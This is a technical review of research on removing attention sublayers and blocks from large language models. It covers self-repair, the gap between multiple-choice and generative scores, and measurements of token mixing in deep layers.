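*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* describes an opposition between adjacent layers that could have a similar effect. It occurs in five of seven model families, and a layer reverses more of the previous layer's update when that update is larger. Removing a layer would also remove the next layer's correction. Because the pattern is weaker in the last third of the network, it is less likely to hide damage caused by removing the last attention sublayers.

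Some self-repair is a side effect of normalization. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalization scales up what remains. If the correct token has a logit of 10 and the remaining vector grows by 2%, the logit gains about 0.2, which offsets about 40% of the loss from removing a head that contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they treat the figure as a rough indication. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to rescaling. The two studies examine different tasks and components, so neither figure necessarily applies to whole attention sublayers.

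Zeroing an output changes the length of the residual stream more than replacing it does. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing one head in Pythia-160M shortened the stream at every token they examined, and that zeroing another could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token. They also found that self-repair varies widely between tokens. For the same head, later components may restore almost none of the loss at one token and more than all of it at another, so an average can hide tokens where the head was indispensable.

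### Whether self-repair explains the tolerance for removal

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that larger Pythia models repaired less damage, even though large models tolerate the removal of attention especially well. In six Pythia models, they switched off heads that retrieve the correct name, using the same kind of sentence as in the GPT-2 example, and compared the models at an equal direct loss of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model restored only about 0.12.

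Much of the difference comes from heads that lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. In the smallest model, these heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits, but they subtract less when the name loses support. In the largest, they normally subtract only 0.2, so reducing that subtraction can offset much less of the loss. Attention heads that take over the work also compensate for less of the loss in larger models.

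If the same trend holds in the Llama models, self-repair does not explain why Llama-3-70B keeps its accuracy without half its attention sublayers while the accuracy of Llama-3-8B collapses. The comparison is indirect because Gupta and colleagues studied one narrow task and a few heads known to matter for it.

Removing many neighboring sublayers also leaves fewer to compensate. *FinerCut* removed every attention sublayer from 40 to 70 in Llama-3-70B, so only the last nine or ten could have replaced any lost token mixing. Self-repair is a more serious problem for tests that remove one sublayer at a time, including the accuracy score. To measure what a single deep attention sublayer contributes, researchers could replace its output while holding all later components at their original outputs, then repeat the test while letting those components recompute theirs. A large loss in the first test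 and a small one in the second would show that the sublayer can be removed even though the model normally uses its update.

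## Reasoning, code and retrieval after removal

Most of the evidence that trained models can work without attention in their deep layers comes from multiple-choice tests. For example, all eight datasets on which Tropeano and colleagues tested attention removal have two to four fixed answers. Models lose much more performance when they write out a solution or a program, although many of these results come from removing whole blocks, including their MLPs.

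### What multiple-choice scoring misses

On a multiple-choice test, the model usually doesn't have to generate text and only has to score the right answer above a few others once. When it generates text, it has to score the right token above every other token in the vocabulary, which has 128,256 entries in Llama 3, at nearly every step.

Small errors can therefore build up. If removal gives each generated token a 0.2% chance of being a mistake that ruins the answer, a 16-token answer has a 97% chance of avoiding such mistakes, a 256-token answer has a 60% chance, and an 8,192-token answer has almost none. Real models sometimes correct their own mistakes, so the decline should be less steep. Liu and Liu use this argument to explain why models without deep attention lose more on GSM8K, where a solution often takes up to 256 tokens, than on TriviaQA, a quiz whose answers typically end within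 16.

A generated answer may also need exact recall, whereas a rough sense of the text is often enough to answer a four-option multiple-choice question. To complete a line of code, for example, a model may have to copy a variable name from hundreds of lines earlier, and one wrong character breaks the program.

Answer length does not fully explain which tasks suffer when layers are removed. Gromov and colleagues removed increasingly long runs of blocks from Llama-2-70B. Accuracy on GSM8K fell as soon as they removed any, but accuracy on MMLU stayed fairly flat at first, even when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which requires no writing, also fell immediately. They take this as initial evidence that deep layers matter for reasoning rather than for producing long answers. But the intact model scored about 43% on MMLU with written reasoning and 69%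 without it, so the reasoning may not have helped, and mistakes in it may have done little harm.

In a more direct test, *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed blocks from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in three ways. Two of the scores used likelihoods, either of the answer options or of the tokens that continue the prompt. On both, removing the earliest blocks caused most of the damage. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle and deep blocks also lowered the score substantially.

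Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning and long-range consistency need the full depth of the network. But part of the extra loss could come from scoring, because a damaged model may give the right answer in a form that the scoring software doesn't recognize and marks wrong.

A stable MMLU score can also depend on one narrow skill. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that removes the blocks of Llama-3.1-8B one by one, starting from the last. Scores on knowledge tests declined steadily, while the MMLU score held up until one particular block was removed, then dropped sharply. Removing only the attention sublayers gave a similar trend. A model can therefore keep a high MMLU score after losing much of its knowledge, and removing a single attention sublayer can sharply lower that score.

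### Generation without deep attention

Liu and Liu provide the clearest evidence of how changing attention alone affects generated text. They altered the top layers of four models so that each token receives only its own value vector, which prevents information from moving between tokens in those layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the fitted scale factors are small, so this change is close to removing the attention sublayers.

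The table gives scores before and after, in percent. BBH, short for BIG-Bench Hard, is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | Layers without token mixing | MMLU | TriviaQA | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | top 8 of 32 | 65.3 → 64.8 | 70.6 → 61.5 | 49.7 → 36.2 | 62.9 → 34.5 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | top 8 of 32 | 62.4 → 61.5 | 69.7 → 66.2 | 36.5 → 23.9 | 58.0 → 40.6 |
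| Qwen2-7B | top 4 of 28 | 70.3 → 68.1 | 61.2 → 57.6 | 78.3 → 62.2 | 59.9 → 35.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | top 6 of 42 | 70.6 → 70.6 | 71.5 → 67.7 | 68.3 → 30.0 | 70.8 → 53.0 |

Removing the attention sublayers lowers MMLU scores by at most 2.3 points but GSM8K scores by 13 to 38. Gemma2-9B is the most striking case, losing nothing on MMLU but more than half of its GSM8K score, although only a seventh of its layers have changed. These sublayers are therefore removable by the usual multiple-choice standard, but not for tasks that require the model to generate mathematical solutions.

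A badly damaged model can still do well on MMLU. In a variant of the experiment without the scale factors, Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.7% on MMLU, which preserves 84% of its lead over guessing, but only 12.4% on TriviaQA and 1.3% on GSM8K. A slow build-up of small errors can't explain the TriviaQA result, because each token in a 16-token answer would need about a 10% chance of a ruinous mistake to produce a score that low. The damage affected every step, but the correct letter on MMLU could still score higher than the other three.

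However, the fitted scale factors restored TriviaQA to 61.5%, so most of that damage came from updates of the wrong size rather than lost token mixing. The losses that remain in the table are more likely to come from lost token mixing, but some could still come from the missing constant part of each update, which a scale factor cannot replace.

### Summaries, code and retrieval in long texts

Liu and Liu also tested two of these models on LongBench, a set of tasks with long inputs, scored from 0 to 100.

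| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Code completion (LCC) | 68.7 → 14.5 | 64.9 → 40.2 |
| Code completion across a repository | 62.2 → 25.2 | 57.2 → 43.2 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 46.5 → 25.2 | 45.9 → 32.7 |
| Summaries of government reports | 29.2 → 19.2 | 27.6 → 23.3 |
| Questions over several documents (HotpotQA) | 12.1 → 10.2 | 10.6 → 10.4 |
| Finding the passage that matches a summary | 19.5 → 18.4 | 12.0 → 8.7 |

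Removing attention harms code completion most. In Mistral, removing it from the top layers harmed code completion more than removing an equal share of heads spread over more layers. When Liu and Liu chose those heads by the size of their weights, the model scored 49.7 on the first code completion task, compared with 40.2 when the top layers lost their attention. On most of the other tasks, removing attention from the top layers did less harm than removing the heads. Deep attention may therefore matter particularly for code, perhaps because code requires so much exact copying. The scores don't show whether the models copied the wrong names or made other errors.

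The small losses in the last two rows are weak evidence that retrieval survives removal. The intact models usually fail to find the right passage, so they have little retrieval ability to lose. A convincing test would need a model that retrieves almost perfectly before removal.

Attention removal is more clearly harmful to the embedding models used for document search. According to *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers*, E5-Mistral, which represents a document by its last token's vector, can no longer distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones after losing attention sublayers, but largely still can after losing MLPs. Models that average the vectors of all tokens are less affected by losing attention, which makes sense because averaging itself combines information across positions. This test doesn't isolate the deepest sublayers.

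### Arithmetic and syntax after removing whole blocks

Studies that remove whole blocks describe the failures in more detail, but they cannot separate the effect of removing attention from that of removing the MLPs. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single blocks from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested the models on GSM8K, HumanEval+ (writing short Python functions that must pass tests) and XSUM (summarizing news articles).

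Removing some single blocks had little effect, including early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama. Removing certain others caused sharp drops on GSM8K and HumanEval+, at depths that varied with the model and the task. XSUM scores stayed largely stable, except when a removal made the model produce degenerate text in general. However, the LongBench results show that summaries can get worse when eight attention sublayers are removed.

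Repetitive text is a common symptom of such damage, but it doesn't account for the failures in mathematics and code. Qwen and Llama still wrote largely normal text near their sharpest drops in accuracy. By contrast, removing block 24 from Mistral increased repetition without a matching fall in accuracy, because the model gave a valid answer before it began to ramble.

The models lost basic skills. In one word problem about chickens, a damaged model calculated that 32 × 6 = 364 and 364 × 7 = 2,448 (the correct results are 192 and 2,548). Its reasoning was otherwise sensible at each step. Shrestha and colleagues then gave Llama 200 short problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and scored only the first token of the answer. Removing blocks near the middle still lowered accuracy substantially, so the drop cannot be due to long answers. In code, removing block 23 from Qwen sharply increased the number of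 mismatched parentheses.

Arithmetic and code both plausibly need token mixing, since a model has to combine several numbers or track which bracket is open. But the MLP in the same block could be just as important, for instance by computing a sum after attention has gathered the numbers.

A rough comparison suggests that MLPs account for much of the damage from removing whole blocks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K fell from 79.3% to 0.9% when Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of its blocks. The base model's score fell only from 49.7% to 36.2% when Liu and Liu stopped token mixing in a quarter of its layers. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different versions of the model and different prompts, and Liu and Liu also corrected the scale of the updates.

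### The gap that retraining leaves

Retraining helps more with multiple-choice questions than with generation. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the blocks from each model and trained the pruned model on answers written by the intact one. When they chose the blocks by block influence, the retrained Llama kept 91.4% of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on generative ones.

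These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests and almost none on generated answers. Even so, the losses in generation are large in absolute terms, and they persist under favorable conditions. Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the weights of the damaged models on problems from the GSM8K training set and tested them on the same benchmark:

| Model | Intact | A quarter of blocks removed | After retraining |
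|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | – | 11.3% |

Much longer training doesn't necessarily close the gap either. The public model Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth has half the blocks of Llama-3.1-8B and received about 94 billion tokens of further training. After additional training by Shrestha and colleagues, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the intact model's score. Its developers reported better results after several more stages of training, so the loss may not be permanent. *Minitron-SSM* (2025) found a similar pattern in Nemotron-H 8B, which combines attention with other kinds of layer. After whole layers were removed and the model was retrained on 126 billion tokens, its knowledge scores largely held, but its mathematics and coding got significantly worse.

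No comparable retraining study seems to exist for attention alone. Saikumar and Varghese retrained models after removing 20 attention sublayers, but they measured recovery by perplexity on Wikipedia text, which can be low even in a model that has lost the ability to do arithmetic.

### Models that reason at length

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so they should be especially sensitive to removal. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* by removing whole blocks from Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on long reasoning traces. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU declined gradually as they removed more blocks. Its accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME collapsed after they removed one block and was close to zero once they had removed a tenth of them.

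Intact reasoning models do better when they can write more. Wang and colleagues varied the token limit from 512 to 8,192. Qwen3-8B still benefited from a higher limit after losing one block, but after losing two or three, its accuracy leveled off at a low value. Removing just one block from s1.1-7B weakened the benefit. This model often looped, rechecking the same cases or repeating one sentence about divisibility until it reached the limit. Retraining on 10,000 examples improved the scores but did not restore the benefit of longer reasoning, and the gap to the intact model widened as the limit rose.

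Song and colleagues located the sensitive blocks more precisely. Removing block 6, 23 or 35 from Qwen3-8B substantially reduced its accuracy on GSM8K, by more than 50 points in the worst cases. Giving the model four worked examples instead of one raised its score, but it still depended on these blocks. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are less clear. One experiment points to the middle and deep blocks as sensitive, while another, in which the model reasons step by step, points to the early and middle ones. A version of Llama trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 was similarly sensitive in the early and middle blocks and slightly more robust in the deep ones.

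Removing single attention heads from block 35, the last block of Qwen3-8B, made little difference for most heads, but removing certain heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points. Only attention was removed, so this result contradicts any general claim that the deepest attention is dispensable. The effect may be so large partly because no later attention sublayer can compensate for a head removed from the last block. It is unclear what these heads do. They might retrieve numbers from the problem or add a constant vector that prevents the model from stopping too early.

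This result does not show that the attention sublayers with the smallest updates in Llama models are needed for reasoning, because the last block is often an exception in studies of depth and Qwen 3 models tolerate attention removal poorly even on multiple-choice tests. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) ranks attention sublayers for removal in Llama-3.1-8B and in a DeepSeek-R1-distilled Llama 8B. Seven of the first eight candidates are the same in both models, all between layers 20 and 27, so training on long reasoning hardly changes which sublayers look redundant on ordinary web text.

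No one appears to have removed only those deep attention sublayers from a reasoning model, kept every MLP in place, and tested the model on problems that need thousands of tokens. The collapse on AIME came from removing whole blocks, so it doesn't show what removing attention alone would do.

### Which attention layers retrieve

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, describe a test designed for attention itself. In a model with ordinary attention in every layer, they set the query and key matrices of one layer to zero and measure how well the model extracts facts from documents in three benchmarks. If $S$ is the average accuracy of the intact model $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{M}^{(-l)}$ is the model with layer $l$ altered, the layer's score is

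$$\delta\mathrm{Recall}(l) = S(\mathcal{M}) - S(\mathcal{M}^{(-l)})$$

They repeat this for each layer in turn. A large score suggests that the layer's choice of tokens is critical for retrieval, and a score near zero suggests that it is redundant.

Setting the queries and keys to zero does not switch attention off. As in the Gate-Norm argument, all scores are then zero and attention is uniform, so the layer can no longer select a token but still adds the average of the values to the stream. If the wanted fact is in one token out of 1,000, that token contributes a thousandth of the average. The test therefore measures the value of selective attention, not of the whole update. (Qwen2.5 models also add constant vectors to their queries and keys. If these stay in place, attention is not quite uniform, because it can still depend on the distance between tokens.)

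The method can also overstate a layer's importance. A head that attends to a sink normally writes almost nothing. Uniform attention makes it write an average over all tokens instead, which could be half as long as an ordinary value vector if the values resemble one another. Accuracy could fall because of this added average, even though the head played no part in retrieval. A score near zero is easier to interpret, because the model retrieved equally well despite losing the head's selection and gaining the average.

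Zhou and colleagues do not report the scores or positions of individual layers, so the test doesn't yet show how unequal the layers are or how many of the important ones are deep. They treat the top quarter of the ranking as the retrieval layers. They took this share from their hybrid models, which keep ordinary attention in a few layers and use a more efficient form called linear attention in the rest.

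One of their results suggests that a quarter of the layers may be too few. After they trained Mistral-7B on written-out mathematical solutions, its accuracy at finding a fact hidden in a text of 64,000 tokens fell from 81.0% to 4.8%. Restoring the original query and key weights in the selected layers raised it only to 5.4%. Either other layers matter too, or the training damaged more than the model's choice of which tokens to attend to.

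The same repair works much better in a hybrid model. HypeNet-2B's accuracy on an easier version of the task, with 128,000 tokens, fell from 88.0% to 48.4% after similar training. Restoring the queries and keys in its ordinary attention layers raised accuracy to 83.2%, while restoring the values instead lowered it to 36.6%. Retrieval in this model therefore depends on which tokens those layers select. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that switching off all six ordinary attention sublayers in Qwen3.5 0.8B reduces its GSM8K score from 35% to zero. Switching off its 18 linear attention sublayers also reduces the score to zero, and neither experiment separates deep sublayers from early ones. Hybrid models also have few ordinary attention layers, so each one probably matters more than it would in a Llama model.

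Other evidence places retrieval at various depths, partly because the methods differ. *AttentionRetriever* (2026) examined which paragraphs receive the most attention in each layer. Only certain layers reliably gave the most attention to the relevant paragraph, and most of these were in the second half of the network. This shows that selective attention continues past the middle, although it does not prove that the model copies anything from those paragraphs. *All for One* (2025) identifies attention in layers 15 and 16 of 32 as critical for mental arithmetic in Llama-3-8B.

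Song and colleagues instead found that retrieval depends on the earliest blocks. In their test, Llama-3.1-8B must find the value that belongs to a given key in a list. Removing one of the first few blocks lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, while removing any later one hardly mattered. The older LLaMA-1 7B also lost accuracy without blocks 8 and 10, where removing one head lowered it by up to 5 points.

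These results are weaker evidence against deep retrieval than they look. The first blocks prepare the input for all later blocks, so removing them would ruin performance on almost any task. When only one later block is removed at a time, the others can still retrieve the same value. Song and colleagues also scored this test by likelihood, which did not reveal the importance of deep blocks on MMLU in their own experiments.

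A better test of deep retrieval would remove several late attention sublayers together and let the model write its answer. Qwen2.5-7B would suit this test because it finds 98.6% of hidden facts in 64,000-token texts on the hardest version of the task that Zhou and colleagues used. If it still found nearly all of them without attention in the last quarter of its layers, retrieval would have to happen in earlier layers.

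## Whether deep layers still move information between tokens

The length of an attention update is a poor measure of token mixing because part of the update can come from the token that receives it. To measure mixing more directly, researchers either split each update by its source or change the information available to the deep layers and check whether this affects the output.

### The context-mixing ratio

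Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split the update by source. Let $c_{ij}$ be what token $j$ contributes to the attention update at token $i$: its value vector, multiplied by the attention weight, passed through the output projection and summed over heads. The context-mixing ratio compares what comes from other tokens with what comes from token $i$ itself:

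$$\kappa_i = \frac{\left\|\sum_{j \ne i} c_{ij}\right\|}{\left\|\sum_{j \ne i} c_{ij}\right\| + \left\|x_i + c_{ii}\right\|}$$

The last term adds the residual vector $x_i$ to the token's contribution to its own update, since both preserve information the token already had. The ratio is 0 if nothing comes from other tokens and 0.5 if the two parts have equal length. In the main version, both parts also pass through the layer normalization that follows attention in the models Kobayashi and colleagues studied.

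Suppose the third token of a text has the residual vector (10, 0). Its attention weights are 0.2 on the first token, 0.3 on the second and 0.5 on itself, and the projected values of the three tokens are (0, 5), (0, 10) and (6, 0). The weighted contributions are then (0, 1), (0, 3) and (3, 0), which add up to (3, 4). This update has length 5, so the norm ratio is 5/10, or 0.5. The part from other tokens is (0, 4), and the token's own part is its residual vector plus its own contribution, or (13, 0). The context-mixing ratio is therefore 4/(4 + 13), or about 0.24.

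Now suppose the token attends only to itself and its projected value is (3, 4). The update is the same, but the context-mixing ratio is zero. No measurement of the update alone, such as its length or cosine, can distinguish these cases. In the last layer of LLaMA-13B, the attention update is 8% as long as the residual vector. The context-mixing ratio would be about 7% if that update came entirely from other tokens and 0% if it came entirely from the token itself.

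The ratio still measures lengths rather than information, so it counts an attention sink as context even if the sink contributes nothing about the text. Leaving the first token out of the sum would therefore make sense in a decoder-only model.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the ratio to BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads text in both directions and learns by filling in masked words, and to its successor RoBERTa. On Wikipedia passages, the ratio averaged 18.8% in BERT-base and 16.2% in RoBERTa-base. Calculated from attention weights alone, the averages would have been 97% and 96%. The ratio also tended to fall with depth. Growth of the residual stream is an unlikely cause, because these models normalize the stream after every addition.

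In BERT's middle and deep layers, masked positions had a mixing ratio of 19% to 30%, compared with 15% to 20% for all tokens. This makes sense, since BERT has to infer a masked word from its context but mostly has to reproduce the others. A decoder-only model has to predict a token it has no access to at every position, so BERT's low average may understate how much such models mix information between tokens.

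### Measurements in decoder-only models

No one seems to have published a curve of the context-mixing ratio by depth for a large decoder-only model. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to two small ones, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, but measured how much each component after attention changes the relative contributions of the context tokens, rather than the mixing ratio. The change was calculated as one minus a rank correlation. In GPT-2, it averaged 0.15 for the MLPs and 0.38 for layer normalization.

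An MLP can therefore amplify the information attention brought from one token and suppress the information it brought from another, even though the MLP receives no input from other positions. A context-mixing ratio measured right after attention does not reflect this later reweighting.

In *Exclusive Self Attention*, Zhai (2026) compared each head's output with the value vector of the token that receives it, in a decoder-only model with 1.3 billion parameters, over 1,024 training sequences. The average cosine similarity was high and tended to rise from layer to layer, which suggests that deep attention in this model increasingly gives tokens something similar to what they already have.

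However, a head's output can resemble the token's own value vector even when the head ignores that token. Zhai found that the value vectors within a text tend to resemble one another. If their pairwise cosine were 0.5, a head that averaged many other tokens evenly and ignored its own would still produce an output with a cosine of 0.71 to its own token's value. The rising curve is therefore better evidence that deep attention adds little in new directions than that it stops using information from other tokens. Zhai also trained models that remove the component along the token's own value from every head's output. At 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 56.2% to 57.2%, so language models trained without this component apparently don't need it.

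### Changing what the deep layers can read

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested token mixing in trained models. They altered the states of all earlier tokens from some layer $k$ onward, left the current token alone and checked whether the model still gave the right answer. They also tried skipping attention altogether.

| Intervention at layer $k$ | What later layers can read from earlier tokens | What follows if accuracy holds |
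|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Their states as they were at layer $k$ | These states need no further processing |
| Shuffle or randomize | Vectors of the right length with meaningless content | Later layers need little of the content |
| Swap one word's state for another's | The wrong word at one position, the rest intact | The answer no longer depends on that position |
| Skip attention | Nothing | The later attention sublayers are removable for this task |

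They shuffled a state by permuting its entries at random, and randomized it by replacing it with a new random vector scaled to the original state's norm. The layers above $k$ then processed these vectors as usual.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested three 32-layer models, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, on naming the capitals of 194 countries, answering 1,000 questions about short passages (SQuAD) and summarizing 100 news articles. These models did badly at arithmetic, so Llemma-7B, a model trained further for mathematics, was given 1,320 sums such as "1+2+3=" instead. The table gives the approximate layer from which each intervention no longer affected accuracy.

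| Task and model | Freeze | Shuffle or randomize | Skip attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, all three models | 15 | 20 to 25 | 20 to 25 |
| SQuAD, Llama-2-7B | 18 to 20 | 25 to 27 | 27 |
| SQuAD, Yi-6B | 25 | never | never |
| SQuAD, Mistral-7B | 30 | never | never |
| Arithmetic, Llemma-7B | 16 | last 10% of layers | never |

The difference between the first two columns of results matters most for token mixing. On the capitals, the models tolerated frozen states from about layer 15 but noise only from layer 20 or later. Between those layers, the models still needed information from the earlier tokens, but those tokens needed no further processing. A harmless freeze therefore doesn't show that deep attention has stopped mixing tokens, because attention can still read the frozen tokens in full.

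Changes to earlier tokens also necessarily do less harm near the top of the network, because few attention sublayers remain to carry their effects to the current token. Freezing earlier tokens at layer 30 of 32, for example, can affect the current token through at most two attention sublayers. Results from the middle of the network are therefore more informative.

Noise that doesn't hurt performance is much stronger evidence against mixing. On the capitals task, roughly the top quarter of the attention sublayers did not need the content of earlier tokens. When noise does hurt performance, the result is harder to interpret because the noise also destroys the first token's distinctive state. Heads that used this token as a sink may then spread their attention over random vectors and write them into the residual stream. But Yi and Mistral also did worse on SQuAD when Ben-Artzy and Schwartz skipped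 attention, which adds no noise. SQuAD answers are exact quotations from the passage, so these models may have been copying from it almost until the last layer.

Results on summarization were similarly mixed. Yi matched its normal score under every intervention that started at a late enough layer. Freezing states from about layer 20 did little harm to Llama-2's score, but noise lowered it much more. Mistral came close to its normal score with frozen states but never reached it.

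In the swap experiment, the models were asked for the capital of Italy, but their hidden state at "Italy" was replaced with the hidden state of "France" from another prompt. They answered "Paris" when the swap was made in early layers and "Rome" when it was made about two-thirds of the way up or later. By that depth, the answer no longer depended on the country's position, but the models might still have read the name from other positions, such as the question mark, that could already have held a copy.

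### Reading tokens that need no more processing

*POP* (He, Fu et al., 2026) uses a version of freezing to speed up models. Every prompt token except the last skips the final third of the layers. Those layers still compute keys and values for these tokens, using the last state each token reached, so later tokens can attend to them. The last prompt token and all generated tokens pass through every layer.

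This worked well even for generated answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 79.7% to 77.3% on GSM8K and from 68.3% to 64.6% on the coding test HumanEval. Removing a quarter of the blocks for every token, chosen by block influence, reduced the scores to 0.4% and 0%. The deep layers therefore contribute mostly to predicting the next token, not to preparing prompt tokens for later use.

How far down the skipping can start depends on the task. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also accepts images, the scores were:

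| Share of layers that the prompt skips | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 65.5% |
| 20% | 83.1% | 65.5% |
| 33% | 80.2% | 63.1% |
| 50% | 78.5% | 34.7% |
| 60% | 38.5% | 5.5% |

When prompt tokens skip half of the layers, the model loses almost half of its score on HotpotQA, which asks questions about several documents, but only three points on GSM8K. The layers between one-half and two-thirds of the way up therefore process the documents in a way that later tokens depend on. This processing could be mixing information between prompt tokens, but the skipped blocks also contain MLPs, so the loss may not come from skipping attention alone.

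He, Fu and colleagues also tried leaving out the skipped tokens' keys and values, so that the last third of the layers could attend only to the last prompt token and the generated text. Qwen3-VL-8B then scored 2.1% on GSM8K and 1.2% on HotpotQA. They conclude that deep layers need to attend to the prompt, even if most prompt tokens are not themselves processed through those layers.

Another possible cause of the collapse is that deleting all those keys and values also removes the first token, which acts as a sink that lets a head write almost nothing. The heads would then have to put their weight on the few remaining tokens. Another measurement makes this more plausible. With the normal version of the method, the prompt's values in the last layers drifted far from those of the intact model, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.46, but the attention outputs kept a cosine similarity above 0.96.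 He, Fu and colleagues suggest that averaging over many tokens smooths out the errors. We would also expect this result if most of the weight rested on the sink and on recent tokens, in which case deep attention would be reading little from the prompt. One could test these explanations by keeping the first token's keys and values and deleting only the rest.

Other evidence suggests that deep attention can work with unprocessed tokens or with only a few tokens. In *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models whose last third of layers computes each value vector from the token's embedding alone. Queries and keys still came from the residual stream. In a 12-layer model, validation loss fell from 0.854 to 0.845 bits per byte, and adding the usual context-dependent values back brought no further gain. The value vectors in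 these deep layers therefore only needed to identify the token at each position. However, the useful token may often have been the current one, since a token that attends to itself would retrieve its own identity.

*FastKV* (2025) compares which earlier tokens receive the most attention in each layer. These tokens change quickly from layer to layer until about layer 15, then stay largely the same. Deep layers can therefore do without most of the context. This stability is weaker evidence that they use the content of the remaining tokens, because an attention sink, which draws attention regardless of its content, would also stay among the most-attended tokens.

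### Why arithmetic fails without attention

Llemma's accuracy on sums fell to chance without attention in the late layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz attribute this to the need to read every token, but their own noise experiment casts doubt on that explanation. Replacing the earlier tokens' states with random ones in the last 10% of layers did no harm, so attention there can't have been retrieving numbers the model still needed. Something else in the attention update must have mattered, such as a constant vector or the current token's own contribution.

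*All for One* lets the last token of a sum read the other tokens in only a few layers and looks for the fewest layers that preserve the answer. In the first 15 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, no token receives information about the specific numbers elsewhere in the sum, because the method replaces each token's state with its average over many sums that have the same token in that position. The last token can then read all the others in the next two layers. In the remaining 15, it can attend only to itself and the first token.

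With these restrictions, the model still solved 99.5% of the three-number sums it had solved without them. Deep attention therefore doesn't need to move numbers between tokens for this task, provided that the heads can still attend to the current token and to the first token, which acts as the attention sink. When the experimenters also blocked attention to the first token, performance collapsed. A head that can attend only to its own token must give it a weight of one and write its value in full, which may overwhelm the result even though no information about the sum is missing.

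The same two layers were not enough for every kind of arithmetic. On multiplication, Llama-3-8B kept 71% of its correct answers and Llama-3.1-8B only 50%. Multiplication may need more token mixing, or mixing in other layers, since the experimenters picked these two using addition.

### Effects on the current token and on later tokens

Csordás and colleagues studied the same question by intervening on the layer that writes information, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K problems. They skipped one whole layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed, relative to its normal length. In a second version, they skipped the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effects only after that position.

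Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed the computations of later layers much less than skipping one in the first half. Late layers had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. The current prediction, however, depended on late layers about as much as on early ones. The researchers conclude that the second half of the network refines the current prediction, using information already in the residual stream, and computes little that later tokens can reuse.

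Late layers could still be reading earlier tokens despite their small effect on later ones. Suppose block 60 of 80 copies a name from early in the text to the last position, where the model has to repeat it. If we skip block 60 at all the earlier positions, the prediction stays the same, because the block still runs at the last position and copies the name there. If we skip it at the last position, the name is lost. Block 60 would then move information between tokens and still show the pattern that Csordás and colleagues found, in which a late layer matters for the current token but not for later ones.

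The second version of their experiment is thus closer to freezing attention than to removing it. It tests whether a layer's output at one token is useful at other tokens, and for late layers in Llama models it mostly is not. Part of this decline is unavoidable, because the last layer's output at an earlier token cannot reach a later token within the network. But a layer in the middle of an 80-layer model still has about 40 attention sublayers above it, so the sharp drop there reflects what the model learned rather than a limit of the architecture.

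Csordás and colleagues have better evidence on reading from another experiment, called residual erasure. They replaced one token's state at one layer with an average state and measured how much the predicted answer changed. The answer should change if later layers still need that token's content. In both the 8B and the 70B model, every token in a simple arithmetic question mattered until about the middle of the network and hardly mattered after that. The boundary was less clear for a question that requires linking two facts, but erasing tokens in the second half again had little effect. The experiment covers only a few prompts, and because it erases one token at a time, it would miss information that several tokens hold.

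The Qwen 3 models show a weaker version of the same contrast between current and later tokens. Qwen 3 32B also differs in where it mixes tokens. Its early layers seem to process each position largely independently, and the model starts to combine information across positions only around layer 40 of 64, where a single layer moves most of it to later tokens. Attention well past the middle of this model is essential for mixing tokens, so it would be a mistake to remove it based on results from Llama.

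### Two stages or three

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz propose that a model works in two stages, first gathering information from earlier tokens and then processing it within the current one. The results on capitals and the swap experiment fit this account well, as does the arithmetic in *All for One*, where the last token can gather all the numbers in two layers near the middle. But where the second stage begins depends on the task and the model, and for Yi and Mistral on SQuAD the first stage seems to last almost to the final layer.

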